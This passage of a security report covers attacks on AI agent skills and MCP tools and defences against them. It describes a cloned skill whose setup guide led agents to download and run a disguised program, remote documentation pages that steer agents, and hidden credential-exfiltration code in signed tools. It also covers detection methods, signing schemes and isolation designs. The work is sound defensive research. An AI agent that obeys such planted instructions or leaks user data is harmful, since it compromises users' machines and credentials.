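Suppose a user had installed both skills while they were harmless and ClawGuard had approved them. The table shows which later changes would have led to a new inspection.

| Change | Where it was | New inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| AIR replaces the documentation page | On AIR's website | No |
| 6 July: the attacker adds malicious code to the copied Paperclip program | In the project, outside the skill folders | No |
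| 11 July: the attacker adds the setup guide | In the skill folders | Yes, once the user updates |
| 30 July: the attacker makes Paperclip's installation run malicious code automatically | In the project, outside the skill folders | No |

The inspection after 11 July would probably have caught the attack. The guide told the agent to download a disguised program, run it and delete it, and scanners often recognise such commands. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *landing-page-design* (2026), for example, gave a high risk rating to an unrelated skill that ran an installation script straight from the internet. Anyone who first installed a cloned skill after 11 July would also have been protected, because ClawGuard would have had no earlier verdict to reuse. But the inspection must cover every file in the folder, because a hash of SKILL.md alone could miss an edit to a guide that it refers to.

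The changes of 6 and 30 July affected people who installed the copied Paperclip program. The setup guide steered agents towards that program, so a host that had accepted the guide would have had no reason to inspect the skill again when the program changed.

The stored verdict on AIR's skill would have remained valid because none of the skill's files had changed. Another part of ClawGuard might have helped. Before the agent uses any tool, the model uses the user's request to list the commands, files and web addresses the task needs, and the user confirms the list. ClawGuard then blocks forbidden actions and asks the user about any that the list doesn't cover. A list based on a request for a landing page would probably not include AIR's domain, so ClawGuard would have asked the user about it. The user would then have had to spot the false address, which Gen Agent Trust Hub had failed to do.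 Even if the user had approved the page, ClawGuard would still have checked the command to download and run the script.

### Four ways to deal with remote instructions

Suppose the shop project's `release-notes` skill tells the agent to follow the issue tracker's online documentation. The programmer, or the registry that supplied the skill, has four main options.

A registry ban on remote instructions would have stopped AIR's test, but many apparently legitimate skills rely on such instructions. Scanners can already look for them. Snyk's rule W012, for example, flags web addresses whose content controls the agent. In Snyk's *ai-sdk* (2026), the rule flagged a skill for reading the current documentation of a code library, and in Snyk's *data-capture-sdk* (2026), it flagged one for fetching a company's latest product data. An audit on skills.sh shows the same warning for a skill that reads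 the current guide to Anthropic's agent library. These skills fetch live pages because a model's knowledge of a product may be out of date, so a ban would make their advice less reliable.

The author could instead copy the documentation into the package. Scanners could then read it, and any edit would change the package's hash. However, the author would have to publish a new version whenever the documentation changed, and each version would need another review. If the copy told the agent to install the latest release of some program, that release could change as easily as a web page, so the author would also need to name an exact version.

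Pinning the page's hash would leave the documentation on its own site, and the host would withhold any page that didn't match the reviewed copy. This would have stopped AIR's replacement page. It would also work if a site showed scanners one page and agents another, since the host checks the copy it is about to use. But web pages change for trivial reasons, such as a new date in the footer, and each change would stop the skill until somebody approved the new page. Pins therefore suit documentation with fixed versions much better than ordinary websites. The host would also have to prevent the agent from fetching the page by another route, such as a shell command.

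Finally, the host could treat fetched text as untrusted data. The agent could use facts from the page, but the page could not authorise any action. The host has to check the actions themselves, because a model can't reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* gives the example of a landing-page skill that may read the project and create files but may not run arbitrary commands. Ory sells a product that enforces such limits, and acknowledges that the product lets actions through if its permission service is unreachable.

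Checking actions can also block legitimate work, since setup documentation consists largely of commands to run. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on ordinary tasks. When they refused every request for approval, agents kept 87.4 percent of their usual success rate overall and 78.5 percent on web tasks. When they allowed up to three approvals per task, the overall figure was 95.1 percent.

Copying seems the best choice for installation steps. A skill that installs software can specify the exact package and version in its own files, where a scanner can examine them. AIR would then have had to list its malicious download there before the review. The agent could still consult live documentation about how to use a product, with limits on what it may do after reading it.

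### What registries and scanner makers changed

Vercel and GitHub removed the cloned skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills had to delete their own copies. Zenity advises anyone whose agent ran the malicious program to treat the whole machine as compromised.

Public records show much less change after AIR's test. Hoppe found the skill still on GitHub in September, three months after AIR's report. In November, skills.sh still listed it with 39,900 installs, almost twice the mid-May count. Anyone who gained control of AIR's domain could give new instructions to agents that use the skill.

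Snyk had introduced rule W012 by 1 May, well before AIR's report, and Snyk's *dependency-check* (2026), an audit from 29 October, still rated a W012 finding as a medium risk. The rule seems to fit AIR's skill exactly. Yet in early December, Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a listing on another registry, still showed the skill passing Snyk's scan with no findings. One possible reason is that the skill's installation instructions are near the start of the file, while the web address is at the very end.

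## Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

ClawHub's scanner flagged the near-copy of AIR's skill because of an undeclared software source. A scanner can flag this kind of mismatch without recognising the attack. It only has to compare what the author has told users to expect with what the skill's files would have the agent do.

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), who work with the security company Palo Alto Networks, turned this comparison into a general method in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, published in May and revised in November. Unlike a hash or signature check, their method, Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV), checks a skill against a record that comes from the skill's own author.

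### Declared and actual capabilities

BIV divides a skill into metadata, code and instructions to the agent. The metadata includes the description and any structured fields, such as a list of permissions. It sets users' expectations, while the code and instructions determine what the skill does.

To compare them, BIV uses a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities in seven categories: the filesystem (seven capabilities), instructions that try to control the agent (five), the network (four), running other programs (four), environment variables (three), encoding (three) and credentials (three). Each skill then has two sets:

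- *D*, the capabilities that the skill declares
- *A*, the capabilities that BIV finds in its code and instructions

*A* is narrower here than in the notation of Li and colleagues, who used it for every action open to the agent.

Undeclared capabilities (*A* \ *D*) are in *A* but not in *D*. They matter because the user approved the skill without knowing about them. Unused declarations (*D* \ *A*) are in *D* but not in *A*. They go against the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions it needs. If a host granted everything in *D*, a later update or a prompt injection could use the spare permissions.

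*SkillProbe*, published in March 2026, had already compared a skill's documentation with its code in this way. It sorted skills into those whose documentation matched their code, those that declared too much, those that declared too little, and those that did both. BIV also looks for capabilities in the instructions.

### How BIV fills the two sets

Ordinary parsers extract what a skill declares (*D*) from the structured fields, and a language model extracts it from the descriptions in SKILL.md and the README file. To identify what the skill does (*A*), the method uses program analysis on Python, JavaScript and shell scripts, and a language model to check the instructions for signs of prompt injection.

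Language models sometimes report capabilities that a skill doesn't have, so BIV applies three filters. It rejects any answer that just repeats the list of 29 capabilities. It requires a quotation from the skill for every capability and discards the capability if the quotation doesn't appear in the text. For high-risk capabilities, it also looks for relevant keywords nearby. The quotation filter removed 5.7 percent of the capabilities that the models reported, but it can't detect when a model has misunderstood a real quotation.

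BIV also uses taint analysis to flag four patterns that combine several capabilities. The table shows how often each pattern appeared among undeclared behaviours in the registry study described below, and how often a classifier attributed it to an attacker.

| Pattern | Steps | Findings | Attributed to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration chain | Read data, encode it, send it out | 2,042 | 58% |
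| Remote code execution chain | Download a file, save it, run it | 1,199 | 86% |
| Code obfuscation | Encode or decode text, then run the result as code | 299 | 90% |
| Data lineage violation | Read one file and write its data to another | 140 | 8% |

Some exfiltration chains in the study skipped the encoding step. The data lineage findings were mostly ordinary data processing that the author hadn't mentioned.

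### A weather skill

Suppose a skill's metadata describes it as a tool that fetches the forecast for a city and saves it to a file. It declares network access and file writing. Its script does the following:

1. It requests the forecast from a weather service.
2. It reads a cloud key from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to programs.
3. It converts the key to Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse.
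4. It sends the result to a stranger's server.

The script never saves a file. BIV would record:

- *D* = {network request, file write}
- *A* = {network request, sensitive environment read, Base64 encoding}
- *A* \ *D* = {sensitive environment read, Base64 encoding}
- *D* \ *A* = {file write}
- Flow: sensitive environment read → Base64 encoding → network request

The theft depends on network access, but the skill declared network access, so that capability appears in neither difference. The two undeclared capabilities are common in harmless programs. Only the flow shows that the key leaves the machine, and BIV would flag that flow as an exfiltration chain.

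A legitimate weather skill could produce the same result. Many weather services require a key with every request, and one standard login method encodes the key in Base64. If the skill's author forgot to mention the key, the two skills could have identical sets and flows. They would differ only in where they send the key, which a declaration of "network access" doesn't specify.

### What BIV found on the registry

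Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills they had collected from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026 and found 250,706 mismatches. At least one mismatch within their classification appeared in 80.0 percent of the skills, or 91.0 percent by the paper's other count. The total includes both kinds of mismatch, so a skill that declares a permission it never uses also counts.

The researchers then tried to separate careless mismatches from malicious ones. Fixed rules labelled the clear cases, and a language model judged the rest by looking at all of a skill's mismatches together. Of the 163,754 labelled mismatches, 81.1 percent were attributed to developer oversight and 18.9 percent to adversarial intent. Documentation errors were the largest cause, at 38.2 percent, and in most of these the skill declared something it didn't do. Credential theft was the largest adversarial cause, at 8.2 percent.

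The adversarial share of undeclared behavior was 96 percent for instructions that try to control the agent, 56 percent for credentials, 37 percent for network access, 12 percent for running programs and 10 percent for the filesystem. A registry could therefore examine every undeclared attempt to control the agent and ignore many undeclared file operations.

The split between oversight and malice is less certain than it looks. About a third of the mismatches received no label, and the 81.1 percent includes cases that the classifier considered ambiguous. The fixed rules probably also mislabel some harmless skills as malicious. One rule assigns the label "credential theft" when a skill reads a sensitive environment variable and also makes outbound requests. Taken literally, it would apply to the honest weather skill.

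The classifier labelled 4,397 skills, or 8.8 percent of the registry, as malicious, far above the share of around 1 percent that seemed reasonable from other surveys. Part of the gap could be real, because the researchers collected the skills around the time of the ClawHavoc campaign. But even the highest count for that campaign would be only 2.4 percent of this collection. Nobody has checked the 4,397 by hand, and *Trust No Skill*, a summary from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks.

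### How the choice of declaration changes the rate

Other researchers have made similar comparisons and found very different rates, mainly because they disagreed about what counts as a declaration.

The Agent Skills standard gives skill authors little reason to declare much. Its only field for permissions, `allowed-tools`, is optional. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined two registries and found that only 12.7 percent of the skills with readable metadata listed any tools in that field. Authors who did list tools most often left out shell commands and network access. The field also has no term for reading credentials or environment variables, so the weather skill's author could not have used it to declare the key.

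He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, judged skills much more leniently, counting the whole of SKILL.md as the declaration and looking only for security-relevant behaviour beyond its scope. Two reviewers independently read all 4,556 skills in the study, each of which included code. Besides the real mismatches, they found that 24.3 percent of skills had descriptions that were just less detailed than the code. For example, a description might mention a summary report without giving the path where the script saves it. BIV's fixed vocabulary avoids some of these false mismatches because it doesn't record exact paths, but when a broad description implies a particular capability, BIV still depends on the language model to identify it.

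Of the 413 mismatches that He and colleagues' tool caught, 212 involved a skill that used a credential and sent it to an outside service without declaring this. Some of these skills' descriptions mentioned the service but not the credential. The mistake in the honest weather skill is therefore a common one.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers all behaviour, whether or not it affects security. Human reviewers checked ClawHub's 500 most-downloaded skills and 133 skills from a set of test attacks. Of the 442 mismatches they found, 218 were declared behaviours that the skill didn't carry out, 183 were behaviours that contradicted the declaration, and only 41 were undeclared behaviours.

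Descriptions of MCP tools don't always match their code either. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one tool whose description offered local weather forecasts but whose code looked up exchange rates. Exaggerated descriptions were the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4 percent.

| Study | What counts as the declaration | What counts as a mismatch | Share with a mismatch |
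|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Metadata and descriptions | Any of 29 capabilities, undeclared or unused | 80.0% of 49,943 skills |
| Pandey and colleagues | The `allowed-tools` list | A capability missing from the list | 59% of the 770 skills with a list |
| Meng and colleagues | Statements anywhere in the skill about what it provides | Any conflict, broken promise or undeclared behaviour | 52% of 500 popular skills |
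| Shi and colleagues | An MCP tool's name, parameters and description | A different function or an undeclared side effect | 9.9% of 19,200 tools |
| He and colleagues | The whole of SKILL.md | Security-relevant behaviour beyond the declared scope | 9.4% of 4,556 skills |

The figure from He and colleagues is probably the most useful for somebody deciding whether to install a skill, because it concerns security and excludes differences in detail, and because people checked every case. The 80.0 percent figure is better evidence that skill authors rarely write complete declarations.

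### From mismatches to a malware detector

Wu and colleagues also used BIV to detect malicious skills. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether a skill is malicious based on the skill itself and BIV's list of mismatches and flows. A fixed rule overrules a verdict of "safe" when BIV has flagged one of the four patterns and the skill also has an undeclared capability of high or critical severity. Critical capabilities involve credentials or attempts to control the agent, and high-severity ones are network access, running programs and reading environment variables.

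The rule is meant to stop the model from explaining away a theft. In one example, the model accepted the reading of credentials as part of a normal login, and the rule reversed its verdict. But the rule would also flag the harmless weather skill, which has an undeclared environment read inside an exfiltration chain. The rule alone decided the verdict for only three of the 906 skills in the test.

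That test contained 404 malicious skills and 502 harmless ones. The researchers compared the BIV detector with a rule-based component of Cisco's scanner and with a language model that read each skill without BIV's evidence.

| | Cisco's rules | Language model alone | BIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 140 of 404 (34.7%) | 278 of 404 (68.8%) | 375 of 404 (92.8%) |
| Harmless skills flagged | 91 of 502 (18.1%) | 3 of 502 (0.6%) | 11 of 502 (2.2%) |
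| Alarms that were right | 60.6% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| F1 | 0.441 | 0.812 | 0.949 |
| Real malware caught | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 14 of 44 (31.8%) | 28 of 44 (63.6%) |

The high F1 score depends mostly on artificial attacks. Only 44 of the malicious skills came from real malware, and BIV missed 16 of them. The other 360 came from two sets of attacks that researchers created for testing, and BIV caught 96 percent of those. BIV still caught twice as many of the real ones as the language model alone, which suggests that the list of mismatches and flows gives the model useful evidence.

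If 1 percent of the skills on a registry were malicious, about one in five of the detector's alarms would be correct, based on its results on real skills. That is too few to block skills automatically.

### Errors in the two sets

Any mistake in *D* or *A* can create a false mismatch or hide a real one. Wu and colleagues had three language models check BIV's work on 69 skills. The majority agreed with 68.9 percent of the capabilities BIV had reported and 83.3 percent of the combined patterns. They also judged that BIV had found only about 65 to 70 percent of the capabilities present. One of the three had done the original extraction for the registry study, and it accepted more of the reported capabilities, 84.4 percent.

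These error rates are high, but they affect some registry figures more than others. Skills with mismatches had about six each on average, so many would still have at least one if a third of the findings were wrong. The 80.0 percent figure may therefore be roughly right even if the total of 250,706 is not. Errors can change the intent labels more easily, because those labels depend on exactly which capabilities appear together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages could change once people check a sample by hand.

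Results can also depend on how the question to the model is worded. Shi and colleagues asked a model whether each MCP tool's description was consistent with its code, and it found 47 percent of the known mismatches. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them but raised many more false alarms. When they asked both questions and had the model settle any disagreement, it found 97 percent with few false alarms. BIV prompts a model for lists of capabilities instead of an overall opinion, which probably reduces this bias when it builds the two sets. However, its final detector still prompts a model for a verdict.

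BIV's program analysis can also miss operations that a program assembles only when it runs, because BIV examines code without running it. It undercounts flows that cross JavaScript or shell files. If the weather skill read the key in one JavaScript file and sent it from another, BIV might list both capabilities but miss the connection between them. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker who had read their paper could evade the method.

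There has been little independent testing. In August, Meng and colleagues wanted to compare BIV with their own tool but found no public version to run. Wu and colleagues plan to release their code and test set, which would let others check the 0.949 figure and try the detector on newer malware.

### What a registry should do about a mismatch

If OpenClaw's registry blocked every skill whose behavior doesn't match its declaration, it would remove about 40,000 of the 49,943 skills. Most of those mismatches come only from poor documentation.

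Unit 42 gives a narrower rule, under which a skill passes if everything in *A* is also in *D*. Skills whose only problem is an unused declaration would then pass. But if a registry applied only this rule, authors could get any skill through by declaring all 29 capabilities, and users would learn nothing from the declarations. Unused declarations are therefore worth checking for, even though most are harmless, and a registry could ask authors to delete them.

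This kind of comparison can't catch a harmful skill whose author describes it honestly. If the weather skill's author disclosed in the description that it sent the user's cloud key to a stranger, *D* would cover *A* and the skill would pass. Pandey and colleagues found more realistic cases. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems, openly published as such. Whether a registry should host them is a policy question that an accurate description doesn't settle.

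The comparison would also miss a change outside the skill's files, such as AIR's.

Mismatches are more useful when combined with other signals. Meng and colleagues added a mismatch check to an existing scanner and tested it on 84 malicious skills and 49 harmless ones. The scanner caught 63.1 percent of the malicious skills, up from 50.0 percent without the check, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell only from 97.7 to 96.4 percent. The gain came from counting only mismatches that a language model rated as medium or high risk.

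Wu and colleagues suggest sorting skills by the kind of mismatch. The 5.0 percent with a predicted multi-stage attack would always get a security review, another 16.8 percent would get a lighter one, and about 58 percent would only need better documentation. This is more sensible than a general block, but reviewers would still have nearly 11,000 skills to read. Pandey and colleagues propose starting with dangerous combinations, whether or not the author declared them. In their sample of 6,309 skills, 397 could both access credentials and send data over the network. This approach would catch the weather skill even if its author had declared everything.

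Pandey and colleagues also suggest that registries write the declarations themselves. A registry would derive a list of capabilities from the submitted files, show the evidence for each one, and tie the list to that version of the skill. They have not built such a system, and their employer sells a scanner that could supply the lists. Still, the idea would fix the most common problem in the registry study, since authors would no longer have to remember every capability. The registry could ask the weather skill's author why it needs a cloud key and where it sends it, and a host could enforce the answers when it loads the skill. The list would be only as accurate as the analysis that produced it. The author would therefore need a way to correct it, and a reviewer would need to check any correction that removed a capability.

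## Signed skills and signed tool definitions

A registry's verdict on a skill, or its list of the skill's capabilities, is useful only if the user receives the same files that the registry examined. The user can confirm this with a digital signature, even when the skill has passed through several other sites.

The chip company NVIDIA signs its own skill folders. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol, would have providers sign their tool definitions. Checking these signatures can reveal tampering by outsiders, but not whether the publisher signed something malicious.

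### How NVIDIA publishes a skill

NVIDIA announced its verified skills in May 2026. They teach agents to use its products, such as the route-planning software cuOpt. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the current process:

1. A product team writes the skill in its own source repository, together with a set of test tasks.
2. SkillSpector scans the skill. The team fixes any high-risk findings or records why it accepts them.
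3. Another program looks for overlap with skills already in the catalogue.
4. Agents attempt the test tasks with and without the skill, and NVIDIA compares the scores.
5. The team completes a skill card, which describes the skill to people who might install it.
6. NVIDIA signs the skill's folder.
7. A daily job copies the skill to the public catalogue. It leaves out any skill that lacks a signature, a card or test tasks.
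8. The user, or an automated build system, verifies the signature.

According to NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust*, a card names the skill's owner, licence, dependencies, credentials, outputs and known risks. The risks should be specific; one sample entry discloses that a skill sends package names to an external vulnerability database and must not send source code. A reviewer should be able to understand the skill from its card without opening the code. But the skill's author supplies the card, so it can be wrong like any other declaration. Checking the signature can reveal later edits to the card, but it doesn't confirm that the contents are true.

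The agent tests mainly measure usefulness. In August, NVIDIA published results for more than 300 skills. The skills raised the average correctness score from 46 to 87 out of 100 and the security score from 97 to 98. Most skills had only one attempt per task. A malicious skill that did its advertised job could score well if its hidden code stayed inactive during the tests.

### What strict verification rejects

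NVIDIA uses a signature format that Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe for AI models, which also consist of many files. The signing program computes a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. NVIDIA stores the result beside the skill in a file called `skill.oms.sig`. Strict verification succeeds only if:

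- the signature on the list is valid under NVIDIA's certificate
- every file on the list is present and has the listed hash
- the folder contains no other files, apart from the signature file

An option to ignore unsigned files removes the last condition. With this option, the verifier still rejects an edit to any signed file, but it accepts new files.

Added files can be dangerous, as the setup guide in the skills.sh attack was. An agent looking through a folder might read such a guide even if no signed file mentioned it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends strict verification for production unless there is a documented reason to allow added files. However, the sample commands in the May announcement and in the NVIDIA catalogue's instructions ignore unsigned files, so a user who copies them gets the weaker check.

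The signature also covers files that the security scan doesn't. NVIDIA signs everything in the folder, but SkillSpector examines only part of it and skips the evaluation files. NVIDIA states in its guide that "signing does not prove a skill is safe."

A signature, like a hash, doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later. Li and colleagues recommend that the Agent Skills standard require scripts to name exact versions of the packages they use, which would at least let the signature cover the choice of version.

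### ETDI's signed tool definitions

Tool definitions need a different design because they arrive from a running server. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed one in June 2025, two months after Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning. The provider signs a tool's name, description, version number, required permissions and schema, which specifies the format of its inputs and outputs. The client checks the definition before showing the tool to the user or the model:

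1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. It looks for an earlier approval of the same tool.
3. If it finds none, or if the version number is higher than before, it asks the user to approve the tool.
4. If the version is the same but the content's hash has changed, it reports tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is lower, it logs a warning, and the host's policy determines whether to allow the tool.
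6. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

A provider that changes a tool's permissions has to issue a new version, so the user has to approve the change.

Steps 4 and 5 look too lenient. A provider that follows ETDI never changes a definition without changing its version, so the client could refuse the tool outright in step 4. In step 5, the published pseudocode records the older version as approved without asking the user, unless the policy blocks that version.

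Bhatt and colleagues claim that ETDI prevents tool poisoning, by which they mean a tool impersonating a trusted one. A signature does prevent that if the client knows the real provider's key. Invariant Labs used the term for hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description. A signature does not detect these if the provider itself signed the description.

Frequent prompts could also be a problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. The 8,900 servers with more than one version had gone through 37,160 updates, with 16,627 changes to their descriptions, packages or network addresses. At least 55 percent of the updates therefore changed none of these. Some of those updates may have changed the tools themselves, which the registry doesn't record. Still, a client that prompts the user at every new version number would often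 have no change to show. It would be better to prompt only when something besides the version number has changed.

### Changes behind an unchanged description

ETDI also lets a provider include a hash of the server's interface contract, a machine-readable specification of the requests the server accepts and the replies it returns. This can reveal some changes that don't alter the tool's description. The table applies it to the shop project's issue tracker.

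| Change to `create_issue` | Does the contract's hash change? |
|---|---|
| It starts to accept file attachments | Yes |
| Its replies include a new field | Yes |
| It sends a copy of every issue to a stranger | No |
| It puts instructions to the model in an existing text field | No |

The contract specifies the form of the data, which the last two changes don't alter. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool starts to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload them some weeks after its approval. Their own hash could miss this because the tool could do it without changing its interface.

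The hash also depends on the provider's honesty. A malicious provider could keep publishing the old contract while its server accepted other requests.

Hashing the code itself would catch more changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) does this for open-source tools, but for closed-source tools it hashes only the name, version and interface. Hashing the code, like pinning a package, works only for a server that runs on the user's own machine.

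### Three releases of one skill

Suppose the publisher of `release-notes` signs its releases as NVIDIA does, and the programmer's host verifies them strictly. The hashes below are invented and belong to one script in the folder.

| Release | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the file received | Host's decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, as published | 3f9a | 3f9a | Accept | Yes |
| 1.4, with one byte altered on a download site | 3f9a | b207 | Reject | Yes |
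| 1.5, with hidden code that steals credentials | c51e | c51e | Accept | No |

In the altered copy of 1.4, the attacker could also replace the hash in the list with b207, but that would invalidate the list's signature.

Release 1.5 passes because the publisher added the malicious code before computing the hashes. It would also pass if the publisher were honest but somebody had broken into its build system, or if a library it included had been malicious. Under ETDI's rule, the programmer would at least have to approve the new version. But the prompt could show the same description and permissions as before, which would give the programmer no reason to refuse.

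### Limiting what a signed tool can leak

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) studies this third case for MCP tools. The attacker controls the entire release, including its dependencies and updates. Every release has a valid signature and works as advertised, but contains hidden code that tries to leak confidential data.

In the main example, a tool uses an outside service to extract text from scanned documents. The company allows invoices to go to that service, but not salary sheets. The hidden code keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to a later request about an invoice.

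The researchers tried this against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that limits which files and network addresses a tool can use. With its strongest controls on, the program blocked every direct transfer to an address that wasn't on its list. But the salary sheet leaked in every trial, under all seven configurations, because the tool was allowed to contact the text service. Meta doesn't claim that the program checks which documents a permitted request contains.

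Inspection before release would not be reliable either. After the researchers disguised the code in their 52 malicious releases, a scan that didn't run the code flagged only one. A short trial run with decoy data flagged 28.

They propose a control called germline execution, which limits the data that hidden code can see:

1. At installation, the host verifies the signature and starts a clean process that loads the tool but never receives user data.
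2. For each call, the host works out which data each destination may receive.
3. It makes temporary copies of the clean process, each with only the data that its destinations may receive.
4. A trusted program forwards a request to a destination only if it comes from that destination's copy.
5. The host discards the copies when the call ends.

In the example, the copy that contacts the text service has the invoice but has never had the salary sheet. The hidden code still runs, but it can't send the salary sheet.

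Aun and colleagues ran 51 attack cases three times under each of six set-ups. Harmless tools completed all their steps in every one.

| Protection | Attack runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus confidentiality labels on tool results | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
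| Labels and a new process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 of 153 |

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves and detected leaks by searching for planted markers, so finding zero leaks doesn't by itself show how the design would handle unfamiliar attacks. They also prove that, if the isolation and the company's policy are sound, the contents of a request can't depend on data that its destination isn't allowed to see. For example, changing a figure in the salary sheet could not change what the text service receives.

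The control adds little delay. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a typical agent task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other set-ups tested.

The design's main drawback is the preparation it requires, since somebody has to label the company's data and decide where each kind may go. The host also can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it must assume that a reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to see. In one test, this assumption blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. The design doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a command to delete files.

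### Stolen keys and old versions

A thief who has the publisher's secret key can produce a release like 1.5 without the publisher's knowledge. Revoking the key helps only once hosts learn of it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for signed agent permissions, describes the time between theft and revocation as a period when nobody can tell the thief's signatures from genuine ones. After that, hosts reject everything signed with the key. That would include the publisher's genuine releases, which the publisher would have to sign again with a new key.

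A host therefore needs a way to look up revoked keys. NVIDIA's guide lists three inputs for verification (the skill folder, the signature and the root certificate) and doesn't mention a list of revoked certificates. ETDI can rely on an identity provider, a service that vouches for tool providers and can withdraw their credentials centrally.

Publishers can also avoid keeping a signing key that is worth stealing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) describes how this works on the package registries npm and PyPI, where an automated build proves its identity and receives a short-lived certificate. An attacker who takes over the build can still sign, but may leave evidence. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, signatures made through the service Sigstore appear in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, so publishers can check it for signatures they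 didn't make. NVIDIA's signature format supports this method, although NVIDIA's instructions use an ordinary certificate.

Outdated releases also keep their valid signatures. NVIDIA's verification command doesn't check for a newer version, so someone who controls a download site could pass off an old release as current. Shen and colleagues recommend pinning each server to an audited version. This prevents a downgrade, but it also keeps the user on that version after someone finds a flaw in it. In Aun and colleagues' set-up, the publisher also signs a statement naming the current release, so a host can reject anything older. The statement needs an expiry date, or an attacker could replay an old statement.

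### Who decides which publishers to trust

Before a host can rely on a signature, it needs a reason to trust the publisher's key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that keys could be included with the host, come from a trusted key registry, or be vouched for by certificate authorities, as they are on the web. Including keys with the host is simple, but the host's maker would have to judge thousands of small publishers.

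A host can trust some signers more than others. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design in which each signer on the host's list has a limit on how sensitive a skill it may sign. The host locks the list at startup, before it reads anything from outside, so a malicious skill can't add its own publisher to it.

NVIDIA signs its own skills, and its guide tells users to download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. The replaced skills would then pass verification for anyone who downloaded the certificate afterwards, but fail for users with an older copy. *Agent Control Protocol* avoids this by delivering the first key through a separate, trusted channel. A host maker could do the same by including NVIDIA's certificate with the host.

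### How many skills and servers have signatures

NVIDIA's catalogue grew from 110 signed skills in June 2026 to more than 300 in August. The August total would be about 0.03 percent of the roughly 900,000 skills in ESET's survey. Other publishers may sign their skills too, but there seems to be no count of signed skills across registries. In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing system for skill registries as future work.

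Kraishan describes signing as "largely absent" from a registry of 21,643 MCP servers but gives no percentage. Many MCP servers are distributed as ordinary software packages, so figures for those packages offer a rough comparison. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that between 2.0 and 6.6 percent of packages in four major registries had a signed record of how they were built. The share among MCP servers could be higher because they are newer, but nobody appears to have measured it.

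Signed tool definitions are further off. None of the registry's 72,606 version records includes a tool definition, so providers have nothing to sign there. Signatures would still be useful for the information the registry does record. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different network host while keeping their names. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. If the publisher had to sign each new address, an attacker without the publisher's key could not redirect users.

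Few hosts seem to check signatures by default. NVIDIA's installation command works with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but its instructions tell users to run a separate command to verify the signature, and don't mention any of these hosts checking it. The exceptions are smaller products, described by their own makers. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* reports that ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, has built-in Sigstore checks. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* describes an open-source host that checks a server's signature before starting it and can either enforce the result or only warn.

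Older software has the same difficulty. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET, has supported its own signatures on packages since 2019 but still doesn't enforce them by default at installation. When a host accepts unsigned skills, an attacker can get past the check by removing the signature file. Hosts can't yet refuse every unsigned skill, because almost all skills are unsigned. But they could record which publishers sign their work and refuse any unsigned skill that claims to come from one of those publishers.

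## Loaders that verify a skill before the model reads it

A signature check protects users only if the host must run it before loading a skill. In March 2026, OpenClaw had no signature check. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a loader that read each SKILL.md file from disk and gave the model the raw text without comparing it to a signature or hash.

Two designs from May 2026 would let a skill into the model's context only after verifying it. SIGIL releases a skill only if it matches a version that a group of auditors approved. The other design, by Alfredo Metere, checks every skill at startup and lets well-verified skills act with fewer approval prompts. Both depend heavily on the quality of the verification verdicts and have been tried only in experiments.

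### How a skill enters SIGIL's registry

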